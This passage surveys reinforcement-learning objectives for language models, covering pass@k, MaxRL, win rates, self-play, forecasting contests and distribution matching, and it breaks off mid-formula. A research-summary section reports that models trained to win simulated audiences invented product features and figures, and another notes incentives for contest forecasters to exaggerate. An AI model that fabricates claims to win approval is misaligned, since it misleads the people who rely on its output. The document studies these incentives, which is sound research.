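$$\ln p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, raising ln p means raising the sum pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 and so on. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this sum a harmonic mixture. The slopes of its terms with respect to p add up to 1/p, which emphasizes rare successes as strongly as training only on the right responses does.

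The resulting method, MaxRL, makes one small change to the ordinary policy gradient. It divides the sum over the right responses by the number of right responses instead of the number of all responses. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with N responses, the average update follows the sum up to pass@N/N, which *RL2ML* (2026) calls the truncated MaxRL objective. Drawing more responses therefore changes the training objective as well as reducing noise. With the sum cut off after two terms, the 60/40 model does best by answering A 80% of the time. With 16 terms, the best share is already 60.0%.

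The table gives the best frequencies for the three-answer model.

| Objective | First answer (belief 50%) | Second answer (30%) | Third answer (20%) | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Pass@2 | 61% | 35% | 3% | 0.42 |
| Pass@10 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 0.34 |
| Log-likelihood (full MaxRL) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |

A user who sees many responses from the fully trained MaxRL policy can infer the probability the model assigns to each answer from how often that answer appears. But with only one response, there is still a 50% chance of getting an answer with a lower assigned probability than the model's top answer.

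Tajwar and colleagues did not see this tradeoff in their experiments. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. On four test sets, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single answers. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. With a perfect checker, MaxRL could reach the same success rate as GRPO with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts.

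The example assumes that the model can never learn whether A or B is right, but training on mathematics can turn an uncertain answer into a reliable one. MaxRL's stronger emphasis on rare successes seems to help with this. In another test, a model with 360 million parameters trained on the same school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO reached its best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook GRPO after about 30, and was still improving at the end.

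### Agreement on one prompt, conflict across prompts

The trade-off between pass@k and accuracy is surprising at first because, if a question has a fixed right answer, both scores rise with p and are highest when the model is always right. Pass@k never falls as p rises, so its gradient on any single prompt either points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1 or is zero. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about MaxRL, which differs from ordinary training only in how much weight it gives each prompt.

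In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain how pass@k and average accuracy can conflict. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another, which they call *negative interference*. Pass@k gives most of its weight to prompts with low success rates, so an update that helps on those prompts but hurts on others can raise pass@k while lowering average accuracy. If no two prompts interfere negatively, the two scores can't conflict in this way.

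In a minimal example, two prompts look almost identical to the model but have opposite answers. The model is right 86% of the time on one and 10% of the time on the other. Under pass@10, the hard prompt has a weight of 3.88 and the easy one a weight of about 0.0000002, so the easy prompt has almost no effect on the update. A single large step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average accuracy from 0.48 to 0.46.

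This also explains the 60/40 model. Suppose there are 100 questions that the model can't tell apart, 60 with the answer A and 40 with the answer B. Both scores favor the right answer to each question, but the model has the same probability of answering A on all of them. Suppose that probability is 80%. Under plain accuracy, the 60 questions outweigh the 40, so training pushes the model toward A. Under pass@2, each A question has a weight of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and each B question has a weight of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The totals are 24 for A and 64 for B, so training pushes the model toward B. The totals are equal, at 48 each, when the model answers A 60% of the time.

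The model's uncertainty in the example is therefore an extreme case of interference, in which any gain on one kind of question causes an equal loss on the other. If the model learned to tell the two kinds apart, it could answer both correctly.

Barakat and colleagues looked for interference in real models. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,000 problems from MATH and kept the problems that a model nearly always or almost never solved. For one model, based on Llama, this left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones. Improving on the hard problems tended to lower average accuracy, and the overall update with pass@k weights pointed toward lower accuracy. The same happened with a Qwen model, although only 29 of its 656 problems were hard. The researchers left out problems of medium difficulty, which made a conflict easier to find, and measured gradients only in the last hidden layer.

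A training experiment avoided both limitations. It consisted of five separate runs, each training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 problems and testing it on 500 others. The last column compares the directions of the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Similarity of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
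| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The gradients began to conflict within the first 125 steps, and accuracy fell as the conflict grew. This supports the explanation, but the experiment covered only one small model, one kind of task and one value of k. In two coding tests, 5.6% of all prompt pairs interfered negatively for one model and 23.3% for another. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the largest weights or reducing the weight of conflicting prompts, but have not yet tested these remedies in full training.

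### Requiring every attempt to succeed

If a model handles the same kind of customer request every day, a developer may care about the probability that all k attempts succeed, rather than pass@k, the probability that at least one does. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is p^k. Its slope is kp^(k−1), so a small increase in p raises the score most on questions that the model already answers reliably.

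For the 60/40 model, the score is 0.6q^k + 0.4(1 − q)^k. With k = 2, always answering A scores 0.60, while answering A 60% of the time scores only 0.28. Mixing the answers never helps, because a set that contains both A and B scores zero. The best policy is to give the most likely answer every time, as under plain accuracy.

But training can settle on the wrong answer. With k = 2, the score is lowest when the policy answers A 40% of the time, and rises in both directions. A policy that starts below 40% is therefore pushed toward always answering B, which scores 0.40. Plain accuracy would push it toward A from any starting point that includes some As. The all-succeed score also creates very little incentive to improve on difficult questions. With k = 8 and a success rate of 1%, an improvement has a weight of less than one trillionth.

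### With and without a checker

The main defense of pass@k is that a checker discards the failures. If a programmer's software tries two solutions and keeps the one that passes the tests, the 60/40 model solves 76% of problems instead of 60%, and nobody has to read the wrong answer. The model's less likely answer is useful here as another candidate to test. Training on single-attempt accuracy alone would optimize the model for a situation this programmer never encounters.

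The second defense is that broader exploration can improve accuracy later. A policy that rarely succeeds gets little useful feedback from ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis tested this on the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that were difficult for their models. During ordinary training, Gemma 2 found a right answer to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when it was trained for pass@8. Its single-answer accuracy on new puzzles was also higher after pass@8 training, at 27% compared with 2%, because it had found solutions that ordinary training missed.

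A trainer can also start with pass@k and switch to pass@1 later. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model for pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then for single answers. It finished with about the same single-answer accuracy as a model trained only for that, and with better results over several attempts. Chen and colleagues made a similar switch in their experiments, with these results for single-answer accuracy:

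| Model and task | Before training | Pass@1 only | Pass@k only | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B), puzzles | 4.7% | 12.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B), puzzles | 10.9% | 45.2% | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, image questions | 62.9% | 63.7% | 63.0% | 64.4% |

The switch helped in all three cases, but the gain was large only for the smallest Qwen model. Much of that gain came from code-breaking puzzles, where accuracy was 1% with ordinary training and 97% with the two stages. The larger Qwen model reached 96% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training probably helped the small model find a method that the larger one found without it.

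Chen and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came simply from rewarding wrong answers. They gave a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses the reward for right ones, and performance got worse as the share rose. On maze problems, pass@k training instead increased the variety among a model's wrong answers, while ordinary training left this variety unchanged. That fits the calculation for the 60/40 model, whose best policy under pass@k is to spread its attempts when it is unsure.

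Neither defense helps a user who sees one unchecked response from a model whose training ended with pass@k. According to Barakat and colleagues, this commonly happens because several attempts may be too slow or expensive, and because many prompts have no reliable checker. The user may get the less likely answer, with no sign that the model had a better guess.

Pass@k can also mislead when an imperfect checker chooses which response users get. Suppose a checker accepts every right response but also 5% of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until the checker accepts one. If half of the model's attempts are right, the accepted response is right 95% of the time. If only 1% are right, wrong responses reach the checker so often that the accepted one is right just 17% of the time. Pass@k counts a set of attempts as a success if any of them is right, even if the checker picks a wrong one. In the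 1% case, the score approaches 100% with enough attempts, while most of the answers that reach users are wrong.

### Several answers in one response

A model can list several possible answers in a single response and attach a probability to each, so the reader still learns which one it considers most likely. A list can also avoid the repeated answers that independent samples sometimes produce. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, listing the top two succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 61% for two independent samples.

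*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason once and then give K different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the confidences. The trainer scores each response separately, so this is a per-item score even though the response contains several answers.

With honest confidences, a listed answer with probability p of being right adds

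$$p-\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model does best by listing the K answers it considers most likely and stating the probabilities it believes. Deliberate errors don't pay, because the weight on each answer's Brier score is only 1/K, well within the limit that Tan and colleagues found for a single answer.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers on three tasks. The first was DDXPlus, a set of medical cases where several diagnoses can be plausible. The second was a version of HotpotQA with one or both of the useful paragraphs missing, and the third was a set of short programming problems. For comparison, they trained a model with RLCR to give one answer and a confidence, and sampled it three times. The table lists the single-answer model's result first.

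| Task | Average number of right answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | ECE of that answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 | 1,782 → 622 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 518 → 251 |

The first answer in each list counts as its single answer, which is generally the model's best guess. The lists contained more right answers than three separate samples on every task. They also took less than half as much text, because separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning. Asking the single-answer model for a list without retraining it worked worse on diagnosis, averaging 0.49 right answers.

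The programming result may overstate the variety, because Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their grammatical structure differed. In one of their examples, two of the three listed programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths. These two differ only in which intermediate results they store.

On diagnosis, the lists lowered the accuracy of the first answer by 12 points. The reward for right answers doesn't depend on their order, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first. The confidences do distinguish the answers, but a model can give an accurate confidence of 43% for its first diagnosis and still be worse at choosing a single diagnosis than a model trained to do that.

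The confidences were also less reliable on HotpotQA. The three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, but the model tended to give them confidences that added up to 100%. Accurate confidences would have left most of the probability for answers not on the list. The reward favors this, but Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough during training to stop dividing the whole 100% among its three answers.

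## Win rates and contests

Pass@k needs a checker, but no program can check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good. Developers therefore often score such responses by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to an opponent's. The judge may be a person or another model.

### A fixed opponent

Suppose the opponent gives a short answer half the time and a long answer half the time. The judge prefers response A to the short answer in 90% of comparisons and to the long answer in 20%, so A wins 55% of the time. In general, a response y earns

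$$r(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\text{opponent}}\bigl[P(\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y')\bigr],$$

which is its chance of beating a random response from the opponent. With a fixed judge and opponent, this reward never changes, so the win rate is a per-item score and the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward.

If the judge knows the right answer, this score encourages honesty. The earlier model assigns probability 0.6 to A being right and 0.4 to B. Here the judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one and picks at random if both answers are the same. Against an opponent that always answers A, the model wins 50% of the time with A and 40% with B. Against one that always answers B, it wins 60% with A and 50% with B. Answering A is therefore 10 points better against any mixture of the two, whereas the model would maximize pass@2 by answering B 40% of the time.

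### An opponent that adapts

In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the current policy, so the policy's overall win rate is always 50%, however good it is. The trainer can still reward each response for its chance of beating a response from the copy, and update the copy as training continues. That chance depends on what else the policy tends to write, which makes the score aggregate.

This makes little difference when one response beats all the others, because self-play then leads to that response. It matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three readers rank three versions of a product description from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A policy that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons against an opponent that always writes C. A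 policy that writes each version a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, and no other policy can guarantee that.

Many reward models rule out cycles by assumption. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each response a single strength, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that, under this assumption, the same policy has the highest win rate against every opponent.

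*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need this assumption. It trains the policy toward a *Nash equilibrium* of the contest, which here means a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. This policy can differ greatly from the one that does best against a fixed opponent. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

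| Response | Win rate against an opponent that gives all three equally often | Share in the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 17% |
| B | 40% | 17% |
| C | 50% | 67% |

Against the fixed opponent, the best policy always gives A, mainly because A beats B easily. But an opponent that adapts would switch to C and win 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives C most often, and every opponent wins exactly half the time against it.

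Simple self-play may never settle on this mixture. When the policy mostly gives A, training makes C more common, then B, then A again. Nash learning also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, which helps dampen this cycling.

Randomizing here isn't dishonest if the three versions differ only in style. On a factual question, a judge who recognizes the right answer prefers it to every wrong one, so there is no cycle and the equilibrium policy gives the answer most likely to be right. But if a response wins because of a claim that the judge can't tell is false, both fixed-opponent training and self-play will reward the claim.

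### Is win rate the only sound evaluation?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a model that follows from preference data alone. They require an evaluation to meet two conditions:

- *Preference-consistency:* with a single prompt, a single response and a single opposing response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's response.
- *Prevalence-consistency:* the evaluation must weight cases by how often they occur. If a policy behaves like model 1 on 30% of occasions and like model 2 on the rest, its value must be 30% of model 1's value plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

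Any policy, opponent and set of prompts is a mixture of single cases, so the second condition makes the evaluation a weighted average of their values. The first condition makes each case's value an increasing function h of the preference probability. The evaluation is therefore the weighted average of h, which is the ordinary win rate if h leaves the probability unchanged.

This excludes some common measures. A model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses in an existing data set doesn't qualify, because the model might almost never write those responses itself. Average reward qualifies only under the Bradley–Terry assumption.

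However, the second condition is the same straight-line property that defines a per-item score, so it excludes every true aggregate by assumption. A policy that sends everyone the same winning story has the same win rate as one that writes many equally good stories, but a developer may reasonably prefer the second. So might a developer who wants a model that no rival can beat, because the worst-case win rate also lacks the straight-line property.

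The argument also does not determine h, and the choice of h can reverse a ranking. Response A from the first example beats the two opposing answers 90% and 20% of the time, and another response beats each of them 50% of the time. A has the higher average win rate, 55% against 50%. If h is the logarithm, A ranks lower, averaging −0.86 against −0.69, because the logarithm heavily penalizes a response for being very unlikely to win some comparisons.

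Preference data are also limited because they record what judges chose, which may not be what is true or good for the judges. This doesn't contradict Zhang and Ranganath's result, which concerns preference data alone, but a developer who cares about truth needs another source of information.

Optimizing win rate directly was also unreliable in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two sets of conversations, using 72 combinations of data, judge, h and regularization strength. The resulting models beat the starting model in 34% to 70% of comparisons. No choice of h was consistently best, and training with the judge later used for testing didn't reliably help. How well the optimization went predicted the win rate better than any of these choices did.

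A simpler method is to sample two responses, keep the preferred one, and train the model to imitate it. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model that learns this perfectly has a win rate over its starting version of

$$0.5+2\,\mathrm{Var},$$

where Var is the variance, across the starting model's responses, of each response's chance of beating another one. If half the responses always beat the other half and responses of equal quality tie, those chances are 75% and 25%. Their variance is 0.0625, so the new win rate is 62.5%. One round of this method can never reach more than two thirds.

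### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used this kind of selection to study models competing for customers, votes and attention. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

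The audience consisted of 20 characters played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Some were fictional, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model being trained learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience's written thoughts.

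A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems. For sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices. For speeches and posts, it counted a message as disinformation if it contained figures that weren't in the source. The table shows by how many percentage points each trained model's win rate against its starting version exceeded 50%, and how often its messages had these problems.

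| Model | Sales gain | Deceptive pitches | Vote gain | Disinformation in speeches | Engagement gain | Disinformation in posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | 0.9% | – | 5.7% | – | 1.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | 1.4% | +2.4 | 7.0% | +5.4 | 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | 1.3% | +3.0 | 7.2% | +7.5 | 4.8% |
| Llama, before training | – | 2.3% | – | 5.1% | – | 7.8% |
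| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | 2.4% | +4.2 | 6.4% | +2.8 | 6.6% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.6% | +4.9 | 6.4% | +2.4 | 5.5% |

Most of the problems became more common. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. Populist language in speeches also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama.

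The study's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates, so the 14% rise means about 27 deceptive pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results, which reduces grading errors but doesn't show how much the results would differ between training runs.

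Deception also didn't closely follow success. Qwen's deceptive pitches had the largest relative rise, 57%, but its sales barely changed. Llama's posts gained engagement while their disinformation fell by 15% to 29%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audiences described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, win rates rose about as much as before, or more. On average, deceptive pitches rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but disinformation in speeches didn't change. So the audience doesn't need to reward false claims for a model to improve its win rate.

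Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing those from Llama with text feedback over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

### Competition, or a judge who can't check?

El and Zou attribute the rise in deception to competition, but their simulated audiences saw only the two messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them. The people in the human test also saw only the two pitches. Without the source, a reader can't tell a real feature from an invented one, so inventing an attractive feature can only help a message win.

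Suppose adding an invented feature raises a pitch's chance of beating an honest one from 50% to 55%. If a share c of buyers check the claim, find it false and reject the pitch, it wins 0.55(1 − c) of the time. This falls below 50% once c exceeds about 9%, so even occasional checking could remove the incentive to invent features. El and Zou also suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalize fabrication.

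Sellers have an incentive to invent features even without a rival, because an audience that rates one pitch at a time, without the facts, would also rate a pitch higher if it included an invented feature. Competition adds pressure on sellers who would rather be honest. If only one seller invents features, the honest seller's share falls to 45%. If both do, each is back at 50%, and every customer has been misled.

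The experiment didn't include this pressure, because the model competed with its own other samples during a single round of training and no rival adapted to it. By the earlier distinction, its setup is close to per-item scoring by a judge who can't check facts.

A study could separate the explanations by independently varying whether the audience chooses between messages or rates each one alone, and whether it sees the source. If deception rises only when the source is hidden, the cause is the audience's ignorance. If it rises only when the audience chooses between messages, the cause is comparison. The study should also train a group of models on messages picked at random from each pair, because fine-tuning itself may make a model less careful with facts. To test for a race between sellers, it would also need several rounds in which two separately trained models respond to each other.

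### A prize for the best forecast

Forecasting contests show what competition does when the judge knows the facts, because forecasts are scored after the outcome is known. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and a coin flip gives each a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 71%, she wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. This lie raises her expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001.

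Her rival has the same incentive to report slightly higher than she does. The only stable outcome is for both to report 100%, where neither can gain by changing her report. Two forecasters who both believed 90% would also report 100%, so the reports would no longer reveal their beliefs. This happens even though the Brier score is proper, because each forecaster is maximizing her chance of having the best score instead of her expected score.

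Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study forecasters who care about both their score and beating someone else. They find that such forecasters should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. A simple case shows why even a small bonus for winning has this effect. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%, and as far as she knows, her rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 80%, whatever the outcome. Moving her own report from 70% to 75% raises her chance of winning from 50% to 60% and her expected Brier penalty by 0.0025. Her chance of winning rises in proportion to the size of the move, while her expected penalty rises with its square, so a small enough exaggeration always improves her expected result. If winning is worth 0.05 on the Brier scale, her best report is 75%.

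The gain from moving past a rival is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the forecaster's belief that the event will happen. This factor is the chance that the event happens minus the chance that it doesn't. It also appeared in Bereket and Leskovec's analysis of overconfidence under GRPO, because rescaling the rewards turns each group into a small contest.

Exaggeration makes forecasters look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision-maker who knows about the incentive can correct for it. They also propose joint scoring rules, which are strictly proper and meant to encourage forecasters to cooperate.

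Real contestants think this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

The best lie is sometimes a forecast that differs from the others rather than a more extreme one. Witkowski and colleagues describe three forecasters predicting a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead reports slightly less than 0.5, she wins almost half the time, because she is closest whenever the number falls below her forecast.

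The same thing can happen with plain answers. Suppose the earlier model, which considers A right with probability 0.6, competes for a prize that goes to a contestant with the right answer, with ties broken at random. If it has one rival, who answers A, the model wins 50% of the time by also answering A and 40% by answering B. If it has two rivals who both answer A, it wins only a third of the time with A but still 40% with B. Adding a contestant makes the less likely answer the better choice, even though the judge knows the truth.

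A forum post co-written by Sempere points out that aiming for a top place differs from aiming for accuracy, especially when there are fewer questions. With many questions, luck averages out, and a forecaster who exaggerates on all of them will usually fall behind.

### Turning the prize into a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty the only best strategy if it picks the winner without randomness. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some false reports must lead to the same results as the truth.

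Their solution is to sell no certainty of winning, only better odds. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), each of n forecasters starts with a chance of 1/n. With a proper score R between 0 and 1, where higher is better, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\Bigl(R_i-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Bigr).$$

These probabilities always add up to 1. The other forecasters' scores don't depend on i's report, so i can improve her odds only by raising her own expected score, which she does best by reporting honestly. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others. Dividing each score by the total would also give probabilities, but it would distort the incentive because the total depends on the outcome.

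The table compares the two kinds of contest for a forecaster who believes 70% and faces one rival who reports 70%. The score for ELF is one minus the Brier score.

| Her report | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 50% | 50% |
| 71% | 70% | 49.995% |
| 80% | 70% | 49.5% |
| 100% | 70% | 45.5% |

ELF turns the contest back into per-item scoring. Each forecaster's chance of winning is her own proper score divided by n, plus an amount she can't influence.

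The drawback of ELF is that luck largely decides who wins. If an event's true chance is 70% and two forecasters report 70% and 80%, ELF picks the better one only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest between two forecasters on one event can do better. With n contestants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, however many events the contest covers.

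For contests with many events, a second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%, but it can need many events. If every event has a 70% chance and the two forecasters always report 70% and 80%, I-ELF needs about 27,000 events to pick the better one 95% of the time, while comparing total Brier scores would take about 230.

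I-ELF also needs a stronger assumption, called *belief independence*: learning about one event must not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, including how well her rivals will do on them. The lottery for one event decides the prize only if the contest is close on the other events. If a forecaster thinks a close contest is more likely when an event happens, she gains by reporting a higher probability for that event than she believes. Several questions about the same election or company could easily break this assumption. The basic version, ELF, rewards truthful forecasts even when events are related.

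Both versions require a score with upper and lower limits, which excludes the ordinary logarithmic score. They also assume that forecasters care only about winning the prize. In practice, organizers would also have to limit entries, because someone who enters the same forecast twice roughly doubles their chance of winning.

A developer training a model does not need such a lottery. Contest organizers use one because they have a single prize to award, but a developer can reward each forecast with its own proper score.

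### Contests with AI forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for both people and AI systems. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) criticized its tournaments at the time for encouraging forecasters to distort their probabilities in order to place high enough to win money, and for discouraging them from sharing information.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster's Peer score on each question is based on the difference between her logarithmic score and the average of the other forecasters' scores. Her share of the prize money is proportional to the square of her summed Peer scores, or zero if the sum is negative.

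In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that prizes proportional to the unsquared sum would have given everyone very little. Applied to past tournaments, squaring gave an average of 21% of the money to the winner and 73% to the top ten. The design had five stated goals, including simplicity and a moderate penalty for joining late. Sylvain did not list truthful reporting as a goal, but in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* he tells forecasters that reporting their honest belief maximizes their total score.

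That advice is correct for the expected total, but the expected square of a total also rises with its variance, so squaring rewards some risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and everyone else says 50%. If she expects 5,000 points from her other questions, she maximizes her expected squared total by reporting 70.4%. If she expects only 500 points, she maximizes it by reporting about 74%. These figures ignore the cutoff at zero and her effect on other people's prizes. The distortion is small for a strong forecaster with many questions, which fits Metaculus's description of the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. It is larger for weaker forecasters, and someone who cares only about finishing first still has the same incentive as in a winner-take-all contest.

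Metaculus reports that 173 AI bots forecast on 297 scored questions in its Spring 2026 tournament, which had a prize pool of $50,000. The winner, GreeneiBot2, had 5,442 points and the runner-up 5,293, a difference of about half a point per question. The uncertainty in each bot's average score per question was several points, so luck could easily have decided their order. Under ELF, each bot in a field that size would have had at most about a 1.2% chance of winning.

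That spring, a team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a difference of only 0.26 points in the following tournament, which had 274 bots. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company that competes in these tournaments.

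These results measure accuracy, not whether the bots reported their models' actual estimates. Metaculus gave all 65 of its own bots the same basic prompt, which tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job and asks for a probability. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt doesn't mention rivals, rankings or prizes. An incentive to exaggerate would therefore be more likely to influence the people who build bots for the prize money. They can push a model's forecasts toward 0 or 1 before submitting them, or keep whichever design placed well last time.

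A researcher can test whether a contest makes a bot's forecasts more extreme by giving it the same questions under two descriptions of the payment. In one, the bot earns its own score on every question. In the other, only the top forecaster wins anything. If its probabilities are more extreme under the second description, the contest is the cause. This test is more direct than looking for overconfident forecasts, because a model can be overconfident without any contest.

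## Matching a target distribution of outputs

If someone asks a model to flip a coin, either "heads" or "tails" is an acceptable reply, so only a count of many replies can show whether the flips are fair. Developers pursue several goals of this kind by choosing how often each kind of output should appear and training the model toward those frequencies.

### Goals that no single response can meet

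A per-item score that gives heads and tails the same score allows a model to act as a fair coin. But it can't require the model to do so, because a mixture of answers never has a higher expected score than the best single answer.

The same problem arises when researchers use a model to simulate a survey. Suppose 60% of a town's residents support a new bridge, and a trainer rewards each simulated answer for matching the answer of a randomly chosen resident. A model that always supports the bridge matches 60% of the time, while one that supports it in 60% of its answers matches only 52% of the time. Training therefore teaches the model to support the bridge every time, and the simulated survey shows unanimous support. Similarly, a model whose practice exercises are scored one at a time can earn full marks for each while writing the same exercise a thousand times.

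Equal rewards don't preserve variety, because training is noisy. Suppose a policy outputs heads half the time, and each update randomly moves that share up or down by 10 points. The average stays at 50%, but 40% and 60% are both less even splits. Further updates can move the share to 0% or 100%, where it stays because the policy never samples the other answer again. More generally, Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sampling noise lowers a policy's expected *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its responses, even if the updates cancel out on average.

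They also show that, when rewards depend only on correctness, an ideal update multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor. A model that wrote half its right solutions in English would still write half of them in English after the update. In real training the mix drifts, and they attribute this partly to accumulated noise.

### Reward maximization and distribution matching

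*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a trained model. One, *reward maximization*, scores each text and makes high-scoring texts more likely. Taken too far, it can destroy the model's other abilities. A model rewarded only for avoiding toxic language might end up repeating one harmless but meaningless sentence.

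*Distribution matching* starts with a description of the target. One of its examples is a model that should mention women in half of its texts, a goal that no score for a single text can express. Suppose 30% of a model's short biographies are about women. The smallest change to the model that reaches 50% multiplies the probability of each of those biographies by 5/3 and the probability of every other biography by 5/7. The relative frequencies within each group stay the same, so the model keeps what it has learned about writing biographies.

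To train toward the target, Korbak and colleagues reward each text with its target probability divided by its current probability. This looks like reward maximization, but the average reward is the same for every policy that can produce all the target's texts:

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}=\sum_x p(x)=1.$$

All such policies score the same. The policy changes only because texts it produces less often than the target requires currently score higher than texts it produces too often.

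Developers who maximize a reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If a(x) is the original probability of text x and r(x) is its reward, the policy earns

$$r(x)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{a(x)},$$

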